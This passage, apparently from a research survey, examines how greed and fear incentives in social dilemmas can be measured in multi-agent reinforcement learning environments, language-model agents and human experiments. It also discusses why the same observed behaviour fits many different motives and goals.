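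Du and colleagues also describe the minimum viable coalition size, which can be read from the diagram. This is the smallest number of cooperators at which each cooperator gets more than under mutual defection. It is two in the linear good, where two givers get 1.2 each instead of 1, and three in the threshold good. Larger minimum coalitions generally require more coordination.

### What the diagrams show in test environments

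To draw a diagram for a long game, researchers need cooperative and defecting policies, just as they do for two agents. Hughes and colleagues trained these policies by modifying the games. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they stopped the defectors from cleaning the river and gave the other agents a small group reward. These changes make it clear which agents are cooperating, but the resulting policies come from modified versions of the game.

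In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew diagrams for four environments. They found fear in a Stag Hunt, greed in Cleanup and a Snowdrift game, and both in Coins, a two-agent game described below.

In the Stag Hunt, a hare is worth 1 and a stag is worth 10, split equally among the hunters, but catching a stag takes at least two agents. An agent that hunts a stag alone gets nothing, when it could have had 1 for a hare, so the fear incentive is 1. If one other agent is hunting a stag, joining it earns 5 and hunting a hare earns 1, so defecting loses 4.

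The Snowdrift game has four agents and six piles of snow. Clearing a pile gives every agent 6 and costs the agent that clears it 4. Suppose that the cooperators clear all six piles and share the work equally:

| Others who clear snow (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for clearing | 12 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| Payoff for waiting | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Gain from waiting | −12 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

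There is no fear, because clearing all the snow alone still brings a net benefit. Greed is strongest when one other agent is clearing snow and falls as more join in, because each cooperator's share of the work gets smaller. The gain at the right end of the diagram is 6, half the largest temptation.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine environments, provides the largest set of diagrams. The cooperators trained on a reward shared by the whole group, and the defectors on their own rewards. Guo and colleagues averaged payoffs over 30 episodes and found fear in six environments: Coins, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement and three versions of Harvest. In the open version of Harvest, for example, a single defector does severe damage by taking the last apple in a patch, which stops apples from growing back there.

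Greed was the main motive found in Clean Up, Coop Mining and an arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone or gold together. The cooperators tend to neglect the iron, which leaves more for a defector.

Kong and colleagues, *SocialJax* and the language-model experiments in *OpenSocialJax* all find greed in Clean Up. The rules may explain this, since cleaning takes time but doesn't directly reduce reward, and if the river stays dirty there are no apples to miss. In *SocialJax*, apples need at least three cooperators, so when everyone else defects, an agent earns almost nothing whether it cleans or not. The game resembles the threshold good, except that an agent loses no reward when its contribution fails.

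Results for other environments conflict. *OpenSocialJax* found both greed and fear in Harvest. Willis and colleagues found that agents in their version did better by defecting, however many others cooperated, which also implies both. *SocialJax* found only fear. In the mushroom game, *SocialJax* found fear, but Willis and colleagues found no dilemma.

Coins shows how such conflicts can arise. One agent is red and the other blue, and each gets 1 for collecting a coin of either colour. In Kong and colleagues' version, the red agent also loses 2 when the blue agent takes a red coin, and vice versa. If the colours are equally common, cooperators collect only their own, and each agent wins half the coins that both pursue, then the average payoffs per coin are R = 0.5, T = 0.75, P = 0 and S = −0.25, so greed and fear are both 0.25. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' diagram but not with *SocialJax*,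 which found no greed. The calculation assumes that defectors and cooperators are equally good at reaching coins. If the defecting policies are clumsier, T falls and the measured greed can disappear, although the rules still reward taking the other agent's coins.

### Unequal agents

The standard definitions assume a symmetric game, as Du and colleagues note. In a symmetric game, every agent faces the same payoffs, so one pair of curves can describe them all. If agents differ, each type needs its own pair.

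Greed and fear compare outcomes for the same agent, so adding a fixed amount to all of one agent's outcomes changes neither. *Fairness over Equality* gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. This prisoner's best outcome, five years, is worse than the other's worst outcome, three years, but greed and fear are each one year for both prisoners.

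A difference in scale can be equally superficial. In one of the paper's experiments, which uses a version of Coins, a coin is worth 1.5 to the first agent and 0.5 to the second, and the first loses 3 from a theft while the second loses 1. All of the first agent's payoffs are three times the second's, so normalised greed and fear are the same for both.

The harder case is when the incentives have different signs. Suppose that agent A has the payoffs of Chicken and agent B those of the Stag Hunt:

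| Agent | T | R | P | S | Greed incentive | Fear incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If B cooperates, A does best by defecting. B then does best by defecting too, to avoid being exploited. Once B defects, A does better by cooperating, and then B does too, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The only equilibrium is for each to cooperate half the time, which earns each an average of 2, whereas mutual cooperation would earn them 3 and 4.

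This is a social dilemma in the ordinary sense, but the definition in *Fairness over Equality* excludes it, because each incentive is positive for only one agent. Averaging the two agents' payoffs doesn't solve this, because the incentives cancel out and the averaged payoffs no longer form a dilemma.

The experiments in *Fairness over Equality* do not include a case like this. The paper plots separate curves for each type of agent in two versions of Coins and two of Harvest. In all four, defecting paid more than cooperating for both types.

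Separate curves still leave out some information in larger groups. One version of Harvest has five agents that earn 1.5 per apple and five that earn 0.5. If four others cooperate, they could all be of the first type, all of the second or a mixture, and the payoffs may differ between these cases. A full description would need to count cooperators of each type separately.

### The self-interest level

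Another approach measures how much reward agents would have to share for the dilemma to disappear. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) suppose that every agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice whatever the others do. To resolve the dilemma, agents must therefore give away at least 1 − s* of their rewards. In the linear public good above, s* is 0.6, so they must give away at least 40 per cent.

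With two agents, an agent facing a cooperator gets R for cooperating and sT + (1 − s)S for defecting, so cooperating is better if the share it passes on, 1 − s, exceeds (T − R)/(T − S). Against a defector, that share must exceed (P − S)/(T − S). Both conditions must hold, so the least exchange is the larger of the greed incentive, T − R, and the fear incentive, P − S, divided by T − S.

Taking the larger of the two discards information. Chicken and the Stag Hunt both have a self-interest level of 2/3, although one has only greed and the other only fear. Their remedies also differ, because two agents that are confident of each other's cooperation need no exchange in the Stag Hunt, while in Chicken the same confidence makes defecting more attractive. The smaller incentive can also change without affecting the result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for example,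 raising P to 2 doubles the fear incentive but leaves the least exchange at 2/5.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the ratios (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S) as separate thresholds for how altruistic an individual must be.

Some games have no self-interest level. The 2023 definition of a social dilemma requires every act of cooperation to raise the group's total reward. The threshold good does not meet this requirement, because the first contributor spends 1 and achieves nothing, and the fourth spends 1 on a good that is already secure. Even agents that shared all rewards equally would not always gain by contributing. The definition also excludes Stag Hunts with strong fear. If the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to −2 in the standard version, a lone stag hunter lowers the pair's total from 2 to 1.

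Who benefits from cooperation may also matter, not just how many agents cooperate. The 2023 paper compares two three-agent games in which an agent either gains 1 by defecting or gives away 3 by cooperating. In one game, the 3 is split between the other two agents, and in the other it all goes to one particular neighbour. On average, the two games have the same Schelling diagram, and both have a self-interest level of 3/5. But if agents can choose whom to share with, those in the second game can keep 3/4 of their rewards, because each needs to influence only one other agent.

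#### Estimating it in long games

Willis and colleagues later estimated the self-interest level for three environments by training agents with different amounts of exchange. They began with one agent and added others one at a time, each learning from its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. An agent that takes an apple gets the apple's full value, while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth.

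They then lowered s in steps and continued training at each value, with five separate runs. The estimate of s* is the largest value of s at which the group's total reward was not significantly lower than the best total observed. The test is demanding because agents start with selfish policies, so the exchange has to be large enough to change behaviour they have already learned.

| Environment | Agents | Estimated s* | Least exchange |
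|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 67 to 71 per cent |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 71 to 75 per cent |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none | exchange did not help |

These percentages seem high partly because each agent's contribution is split six ways. At s = 0.29, an agent values a reward to any one of the others two-fifths as much as the same reward to itself. In Clean Up, exchange also produced a division of labour, in which one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got all its reward from its share of the others' rewards.

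The estimates depend on the statistical test and on how training began. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have raised the estimate by one step. Groups that started with agents trained only alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than the estimate. The method therefore measures how much exchange agents need to escape a selfish pattern, which may be more than they need to avoid one.

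It also measures how well agents learn. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test in *SocialJax*, varying how much an agent values another's reward relative to its own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a fully shared reward). In Clean Up, the mean return was 1,780 at 0.5 but only 970 at 1. Incentives cannot explain the drop, because full sharing aligns the agents' interests completely. More likely, agents find it harder to tell which of their own actions helped when everyone receives the same reward.

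The table below combines the two sets of results from *SocialJax*. The ratio is the smallest one tested that achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return.

| Smallest sufficient ratio | Environments with fear | Environments with mainly greed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | Coop Mining |
| 0.5 | Coins, Mushrooms | Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma arena |
| 0.75 | Harvest (closed), Harvest (partnership) | none |
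| 1 | Harvest (open), Gift Refinement | none |

The four environments that needed a ratio above 0.5 all have fear, but nine environments are too few to establish a pattern, and the ratios tested were far apart. Two environments with fear and two with greed needed a ratio of 0.5, so one cannot tell from the ratio alone whether agents need protection from defectors or less temptation to exploit cooperators.

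## Why the same defection fits several motives

An agent can defect in a game with a positive greed incentive without defecting out of greed. The incentive means that an agent can gain by defecting on a cooperator. People often infer the motive from the incentive and the defection, but neither establishes what led this particular agent to defect.

### Three agents that all defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the greed incentive is 2 and the fear incentive is 1. Suppose three agents each play it once. An optimist expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.9, and a pessimist puts that probability at 0.1. Both choose the action with the higher expected payoff. A rule-follower defects regardless of the payoffs or the partner.

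| Agent | Belief that the partner cooperates (p) | Gain from greed, p(T − R) | Gain from fear, (1 − p)(P − S) | Total expected gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Defect |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Defect |
| Rule-follower | none | plays no part | plays no part | plays no part | Defect |

Most of the optimist's gain from defecting comes from greed and most of the pessimist's comes from fear, but an observer who sees only the three defections can't tell which agent is which. Watching more rounds would not help while the agents' beliefs stay the same, because all three would keep defecting.

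The optimist and the pessimist have identical preferences, since each cares only about its own payoff, but they differ in what they expect. Even a method that recovered an agent's preferences perfectly could therefore not separate greed from fear without also recovering p.

Even when p is known, "the optimist defects out of greed" could mean that greed supplies most of the gain, which is true, or that the optimist would have cooperated without the greed incentive, which is false. If T fell to 3, the greed incentive would be zero, but the optimist would still gain 0.1 by defecting, all of it from fear.

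An agent that cares about its partner may defect too. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models altruism by adding the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight α, to the player's own. In the game above, the expected gain from defecting becomes p(2 − 3α) + (1 − p)(1 − 4α). An agent that values its partner's payoff half as much as its own (α = 0.5) and expects cooperation with probability 0.9 still gains 0.35 by defecting.

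When fear exceeds greed, whether an agent cooperates can depend on what it expects its partner to do. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the same half-altruistic agent cooperates if it believes its partner will cooperate with probability p = 0.9, and defects if p = 0.1. Hashidate proves that such games can have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium under the same payoffs and the same accurate information about how altruistic people are. So if one group defects and another cooperates, the first is not necessarily more selfish.

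Choices alone don't reveal an agent's beliefs, so some researchers ask the agent what it believes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) has language models play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, and collects both their choices and their stated beliefs about the other player. Reinforcement-learning agents usually don't report beliefs, and the beliefs a language model reports may not match what produced its choice.

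### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, every policy is optimal for that reward. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function but does not guarantee that it is the one the agent has.

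Games make the problem worse, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives the example of two players who both hunt the stag in a Stag Hunt. If each is responding as well as possible to the other, R is at least as large as T for both, but this does not constrain P or S. The payoffs R = 2, T = 0, S = 0 and P = −1 also fit the observation, and a game with these payoffs has neither greed nor fear, so it is not a dilemma.

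The same reasoning applies when two agents defect on each other. If each is responding as well as possible, each values P at least as much as S, so the fear incentive, P − S, is not negative for either agent. T − R could have any value, because neither agent faced a cooperator. Mutual defection alone is therefore no evidence that the agents value what they could gain by exploiting a cooperator.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its motives than one that always chooses the best action. Many models assume that an agent usually picks the better action and errs more often when the difference in payoff is small. How often it defects then indicates how much it gains by defecting. Freihaut and Ramponi use a version of this assumption, entropy regularisation, to ensure that a game has only one equilibrium. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, under entropy regularisation,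 an observer can resolve the ambiguity about an agent's reward by watching it pursue the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

A single game is not enough to distinguish the optimist from the pessimist. Suppose an agent defects 87 per cent of the time. In the standard model, the log odds of defecting equal the expected gain from defecting multiplied by the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. A rate of 87 per cent means that this product is about 1.9. The agent could be the optimist, with a gain of 1.9 and a sensitivity of 1, or the pessimist, with a gain of 1.1 and a sensitivity of 1.73.

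### Allowing for irrational agents

All these results assume that the agent is good at maximising its reward, or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

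Three of their constructions, applied to an agent that always defects, are:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner outputs defection regardless. This is the rule-follower.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for the act of defecting, and its planner maximises immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for the act of defecting, and its planner picks the worst action available.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Describing any of the three constructions takes little more than describing the policy itself, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing the sign of a reward and having the planner minimise it adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account of an agent's biases is probably longer.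 Watching the agent in more environments may not help either, since an irrational planner could produce any behaviour there too. They conclude that an observer needs an assumption about what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

They were writing about inferring human preferences. Researchers who train an agent know more about it, including the algorithm that produced its policy, so they can reasonably dismiss the idea that a network trained to earn reward is trying to lose it. The rule-follower is harder to dismiss, because training in a game where defecting always earns more could easily produce a policy that defects regardless of payoffs.

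A practical compromise is to allow certain kinds of error and estimate them together with the preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* for three language models in a public goods game, a game about averting a collective loss and a game about a shared resource. They estimate how much weight each model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They also estimate five features of its decision-making: how closely its choices follow those weights, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. They note that a low contribution could reflect little concern for others, short-sighted planning or heavy discounting.

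The estimated preferences depended on the setting. In 15 tasks without a strategic opponent, all three models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight, but in every game the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Estimates from one game still helped predict choices in the others, so the estimates captured something stable about how the models play games.

In these experiments, the partner followed a scripted rule that the prompt disclosed, so there is little doubt about what the model should expect. But the estimates still don't distinguish greed from fear, because a weight near zero on the partner's payoff indicates self-interest, which the optimist and the pessimist share. The public goods game can't separate the two motives either, because it is linear, like the earlier one.

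### The training reward and the goal

Researchers know a reinforcement-learning agent's training reward because they wrote it, but the agent's goal may not be to maximise that reward. Training favours policies that collect more reward, and several goals can lead to the same actions during training.

The table below shows four goals an agent might have after training in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each pair of numbers gives the gain from defecting, measured by that goal, first against a cooperator and then against a defector. The changed game has T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 2.

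| Goal | Original game | Changed game | Choice in the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high payoff for itself | 2, 1 | −1, −1 | Cooperate |
| A low payoff for its partner | 3, 4 | 1, 1 | Defect |
| Finishing ahead of its partner | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | Either |
| The act of defecting | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Defect |

In the original game, all four goals favour defecting whatever the partner does. An agent with any of them would collect the same training reward, so training on that reward does not favour one goal over another. Only an agent that pursues its own payoff defects because of T − R or P − S. In the changed game, agents with different goals would act differently, provided they can observe the new payoffs.

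*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a similar gap in a simple environment. The paper scores a goal by how well it predicts an agent's actions, assuming the agent pursues it with some degree of skill. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares, the researchers enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. As the area grew, the training reward became a weaker predictor of the policy, because more policies would have done well on it. A narrower goal predicted the policy better, even though the policy was optimal for the training reward, because the agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, as it would if only those were rewarded.

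### Predicting the agent in a new setting

Even if behaviour doesn't identify an agent's goal, it may still narrow down what the agent could do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate by how much in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts what follows from each action in the training environment.

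Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The patient's blood pressure is high in 40 per cent of cases, and the outcome is either good or bad. Doctors then want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that always makes blood pressure high. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models the system could have, which agree on everything observed in training. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40 per cent and treatment 0 in 80 per cent, so an observer can't know which treatment the system will choose.

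The general result gives the smallest advantage that one action could have over another in the agent's model. Let utility lie between 0 and 1, and suppose an intervention fixes some variable Z at the value z. When the agent has no other information about the case, the smallest advantage of action a over action b is

E(a) − E(b) − [1 − P(b)]

Here E(a) is the average utility that action a brought in training, counting cases without Z = z as zero, and E(b) is the same average for action b. P(b) is the share of cases with Z = z when the agent takes action b. If the result is positive, the observer can rule out b. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the result is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. Neither result is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

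The formula also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dividing the payoffs by 5 gives T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0. Suppose partners cooperated in a share q of training games, and the intervention makes the partner cooperate. The smallest advantage of defecting is then q − 0.6q − (1 − q), or 1.4q − 1. If partners cooperated 90 per cent of the time in training, this is 0.26, so the agent is certain to defect. If they cooperated 10 per cent of the time, it is −0.86, and the observer can rule out nothing. The smallest advantage is positive only if partners cooperated in more than about 71 per cent of training games.

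The uncertainty comes from the training games in which the partner defected. The agent may believe, for example, that partners defect when apples are scarce and that scarcity also changes the payoff of each action. The observer can't tell from its training behaviour what payoffs it would expect if such a partner were forced to cooperate. If the observer knew that the agent believed its payoffs depended only on the two moves, there would be no uncertainty, and the advantage of defecting would be 0.4.

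Bellot and colleagues prove that evidence from several environments can tighten these limits. They also prove that if the agent learns that something has changed, but the observer knows nothing about the change, the agent's past behaviour rules out no action.

The limits above assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility, but the agent may instead have learned a proxy that correlated with reward in training. If the medical system's proxy for a good outcome agrees with at least 90 per cent of the observed good outcomes, the two limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the proxy relates to the observed outcomes, both limits fall to −1 and provide no information.

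Predicting an agent's choice correctly doesn't necessarily reveal its motive. An observer could predict with certainty that the optimist, the pessimist and the rule-follower will all defect in the original game, but this wouldn't help the observer tell them apart.

### Recovering motives that researchers assigned

Researchers can test inference from behaviour by giving agents known motives and checking whether a classifier can recover them. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule did this by prompting Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". These were the moral alignments of Dungeons & Dragons, which cross good, neutral and evil with lawful, neutral and chaotic.

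In the final phase, the agent crossed a grid of 100 rooms. Some rooms held objects that tested its motivation, such as a heavy golden idol, which a wealth-seeker should take and a character in a hurry should leave. Others held moral dilemmas that tested its alignment. The phase produced 17,400 episodes. Starace and Soule trained and tested their classifiers on 10,338 of them, which contained about 1.2 million steps.

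| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy achieved | Share of available information recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% | 97% |
| Belief system | 9 | 11% | 34% | 16% |
| Both together | 36 | 3% | 34% | not reported |

The classifiers that predicted a character's belief system by reading the steps in sequence reached at most 24 per cent accuracy, and making them larger did not help. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 34 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from 23 per cent for lawful neutral characters to 59 per cent for chaotic evil ones, and it tended to label ambiguous characters as true neutral. Starace and Soule attribute this range to some actions fitting more outlooks than others. A character may help someone out of compassion, duty or respect for a rule, while betrayal fits fewer outlooks.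 But evil characters did not always act distinctively. One chaotic evil character reported an abusive warden to the authorities, explaining that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent.

These "belief systems" are moral outlooks, unrelated to p, the probability an agent assigns to its partner cooperating, so the low score of 34 per cent doesn't measure how hard it is to recover a belief about a partner. The motivations don't correspond to greed and fear either. A wealth-seeker collects treasure without exploiting a cooperator, and a safety-seeker avoids danger in general rather than exploitation by a partner.

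The high score for motivations depended on favourable conditions. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and had only four options. The designers chose objects that an agent would treat differently depending on which of the four motivations it had, whereas greed and fear lead to the same action in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Starace and Soule also kept only episodes in which the agent's actions matched its assigned profile by at least 70 per cent on their scale. In the final phase, the classifiers' input included the agent's questions, some of which revealed its motivation, such as one about what a sceptre was worth. Nobody assigns a motive to a reinforcement-learning agent, so there are no labels for a classifier to learn from.

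The result also transferred poorly to other models. When Starace and Soule applied the same classifiers to characters played by three other language models, accuracy for motivations fell to between 59 and 64 per cent. The classifiers still recognised wealth-seekers but failed on safety-seekers. Accuracy for belief systems fell to between 11 and 22 per cent, and the classifier labelled 99 per cent of episodes from the largest model, Llama 3.3-70B, as lawful good.

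The pattern that does carry over is that motives were easy to recover when they led to different actions, while outlooks were hard to recover when several led to the same action. A classifier of greedy and fearful agents would also need checking on each new model, because one that works on the agents it was trained on may fail on others without warning.

### Whether an agent has a goal at all

The discussion so far has taken for granted that an agent's motive is something to be discovered. Researchers disagree about this.

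MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour. Their measure compares two predictions of each action, one from the best-fitting model of an agent that pursues the goal and one from pure chance. The score is the average difference between the log probabilities that the two predictions give to the action taken. For example, a mouse choosing between left and right scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese if it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if it always moves towards the cheese, and 0 if it moves at random.

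This approach is appealing because it applies one standard to every system, whatever it is made of, and because a claim about a goal can be refuted. An agent also scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. But an agent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, whether it is the rule-follower or the optimist, scores 0.69 for all four goals in the earlier table. It even scores 0.69 for the goal of earning as little as possible, because the measure treats consistent failure as no less informative than consistent success.

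MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the situations in which the agent was observed. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour when the situation changes. On this view, one game gives little reason to call an agent greedy, and there is more reason if that description correctly predicts what the agent does when its partner or payoffs change.

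Others hold that a goal must correspond to something inside the agent, and their best argument is that a motive is supposed to be a cause. The optimist defects because of an internal state that represents its partner as likely to cooperate, and the rule-follower has no such state. They behave identically in this game, so any difference between them must be internal. MacDermott and colleagues agree that researchers could identify a network's goals more reliably across situations by understanding its internal workings, though they consider this much harder than observing its behaviour.

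In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reply that different networks, or different parts of one network, can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

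The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument. It required a classifier to find a pattern common to hundreds of separately trained networks, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of classifier could explain the failure. Testing whether one particular agent tracks its partner's behaviour is easier, and a researcher can examine the network's activity during play as well as its weights.

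Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue mainly that a goal can always be described more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. They add that any measurement depends on the model used to make it, especially when agents respond to each other. If one mouse sees another turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A researcher analysing this case must make assumptions about how each mouse reasons about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

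In the three-agent example, an analyst who assumes that the defector expects cooperation with probability 0.9 will attribute the defection to greed, while one who assumes 0.1 will attribute the same defection to fear.

Some assumptions are better than others. The analyst can compare them by how well they predict the agent's choices in other games, and can avoid the problem of mutual reasoning by using a partner that follows a fixed rule. Telling greed from fear also requires only a choice between a few specific explanations, not a complete description of the agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, but they would rather place agents in realistic simulations and observe how their behaviour changes under different constraints. Such simulations would also provide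 the evidence that MacDermott and colleagues need to separate true goals from spurious ones.

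## Experiments on people that separate greed from fear

Psychologists and economists face the same problem with people, because a greedy player and a fearful one may both defect. Experimenters have tried to separate the two motives by removing one incentive, changing the size of each, measuring players' beliefs and attitudes, and adding a choice that protects a player without exploiting anyone.

### Removing one incentive

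*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) compared two rules for a group effort that may fail if too few people contribute. Under a money-back guarantee, contributors lost nothing if the effort failed, which removes the fear incentive. Under a "fair share" rule, everyone had to contribute if the effort succeeded, which removes the greed incentive. In three replications, the guarantee did no better than having neither rule, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly.

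Dawes and colleagues had expected this, because a player who thinks the guarantee will persuade others to contribute can expect the effort to succeed anyway, and so has a reason to keep the money. The fair-share rule avoids this problem, because a player who expects success also expects to have to pay.

The five-agent threshold good from earlier illustrates the argument. Each agent either keeps its one unit or contributes it, and everyone receives 2 if at least three agents contribute. The table shows what an agent gains by keeping its unit under each rule.

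| Others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money-back guarantee | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair share | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent expects each of the others to give independently with the same probability. Without either rule, it always does better by keeping its unit. Giving is better under the guarantee only if that probability is below about 54 per cent, and under the fair-share rule only if it is above about 46 per cent. An agent that expects more giving from others therefore has less incentive to give under the guarantee and more under the fair-share rule.

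So the experiment doesn't show that greed is the stronger motive. The guarantee removed the fear incentive, but it may also have made players more confident that others would contribute, which gives the greed incentive more weight. Participants' expectations partly supported this account, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that it did not fully explain the result and that motives also mattered. The fair-share rule may also appeal to people who dislike unfairness and are willing to pay once nobody can avoid paying.

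### A fear incentive without fear

Another approach is to use a game that has only one of the incentives. In 2003, the sociologist Brent Simpson did this to test whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear. In his Greed Dilemma, which has no fear incentive, men cooperated less than women. *Sex Differences in Cooperation*, by Simpson and Van Vugt, gives the cooperation rates in two studies as 22 and 33 per cent for men, and 47 and 57 per cent for women. Simpson expected women to cooperate less than men in his Fear Dilemma, which has no greed incentive, but the results did not show this.

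Kuwabara's *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* attributes this to the lack of any real risk, since the partner had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator. If players therefore think the partner is almost certain to cooperate (p close to 1), even a large P − S adds almost nothing to their expected gain from defecting.

Kuwabara's alternative, the Fear-of-Greed Dilemma, gives the participant and the partner different payoffs, so that only the partner gains by exploiting the other. For example, the participant could have Stag Hunt payoffs and the partner Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. A self-interested partner would then always defect, and a participant who realised this would defect in self-defence. In Kuwabara's experiments with such a game, 26 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men cooperated. Women and men expected different behaviour from their partners, which helped to explain the gap.

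Simpson accepted Kuwabara's criticism, and Simpson's review with Van Vugt omits the original fear test and uses the trust game as further evidence. A truster can send money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Only the truster has an incentive based on fear, and only the trustee has one based on greed. Women tend to send less than men, with some exceptions, and men tend to return less than women. Splitting the incentives between two roles separates them neatly, although a truster who sends little may dislike risk in general rather than fear exploitation.

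People can also be afraid of a partner who has nothing to gain by attacking. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which two players start with 500 yen each and can press a button. Only the first press counts, and it costs the player who pressed 100 yen and the other player 400.

A player who attacks a peaceful opponent ends up with 400 yen instead of 500, so the greed incentive is −100. If both attack and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect 250 yen, whereas a player who holds back against an attacker ends up with 100, so the fear incentive is 150. A player who cares only about money does better by attacking if the chance that the opponent will attack is above 40 per cent.

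In an earlier experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, nearly half of the participants attacked when both players had an attack button. When the opponent had no button, only one of 26 did. This suggests that the attacks came from fear rather than spite. A player may fear that the opponent will attack out of fear, even though neither profits from an unprovoked attack. A partner's greed is therefore not the only possible source of fear, although Kuwabara's objection holds for games in which players trust each other to see that defecting is pointless.

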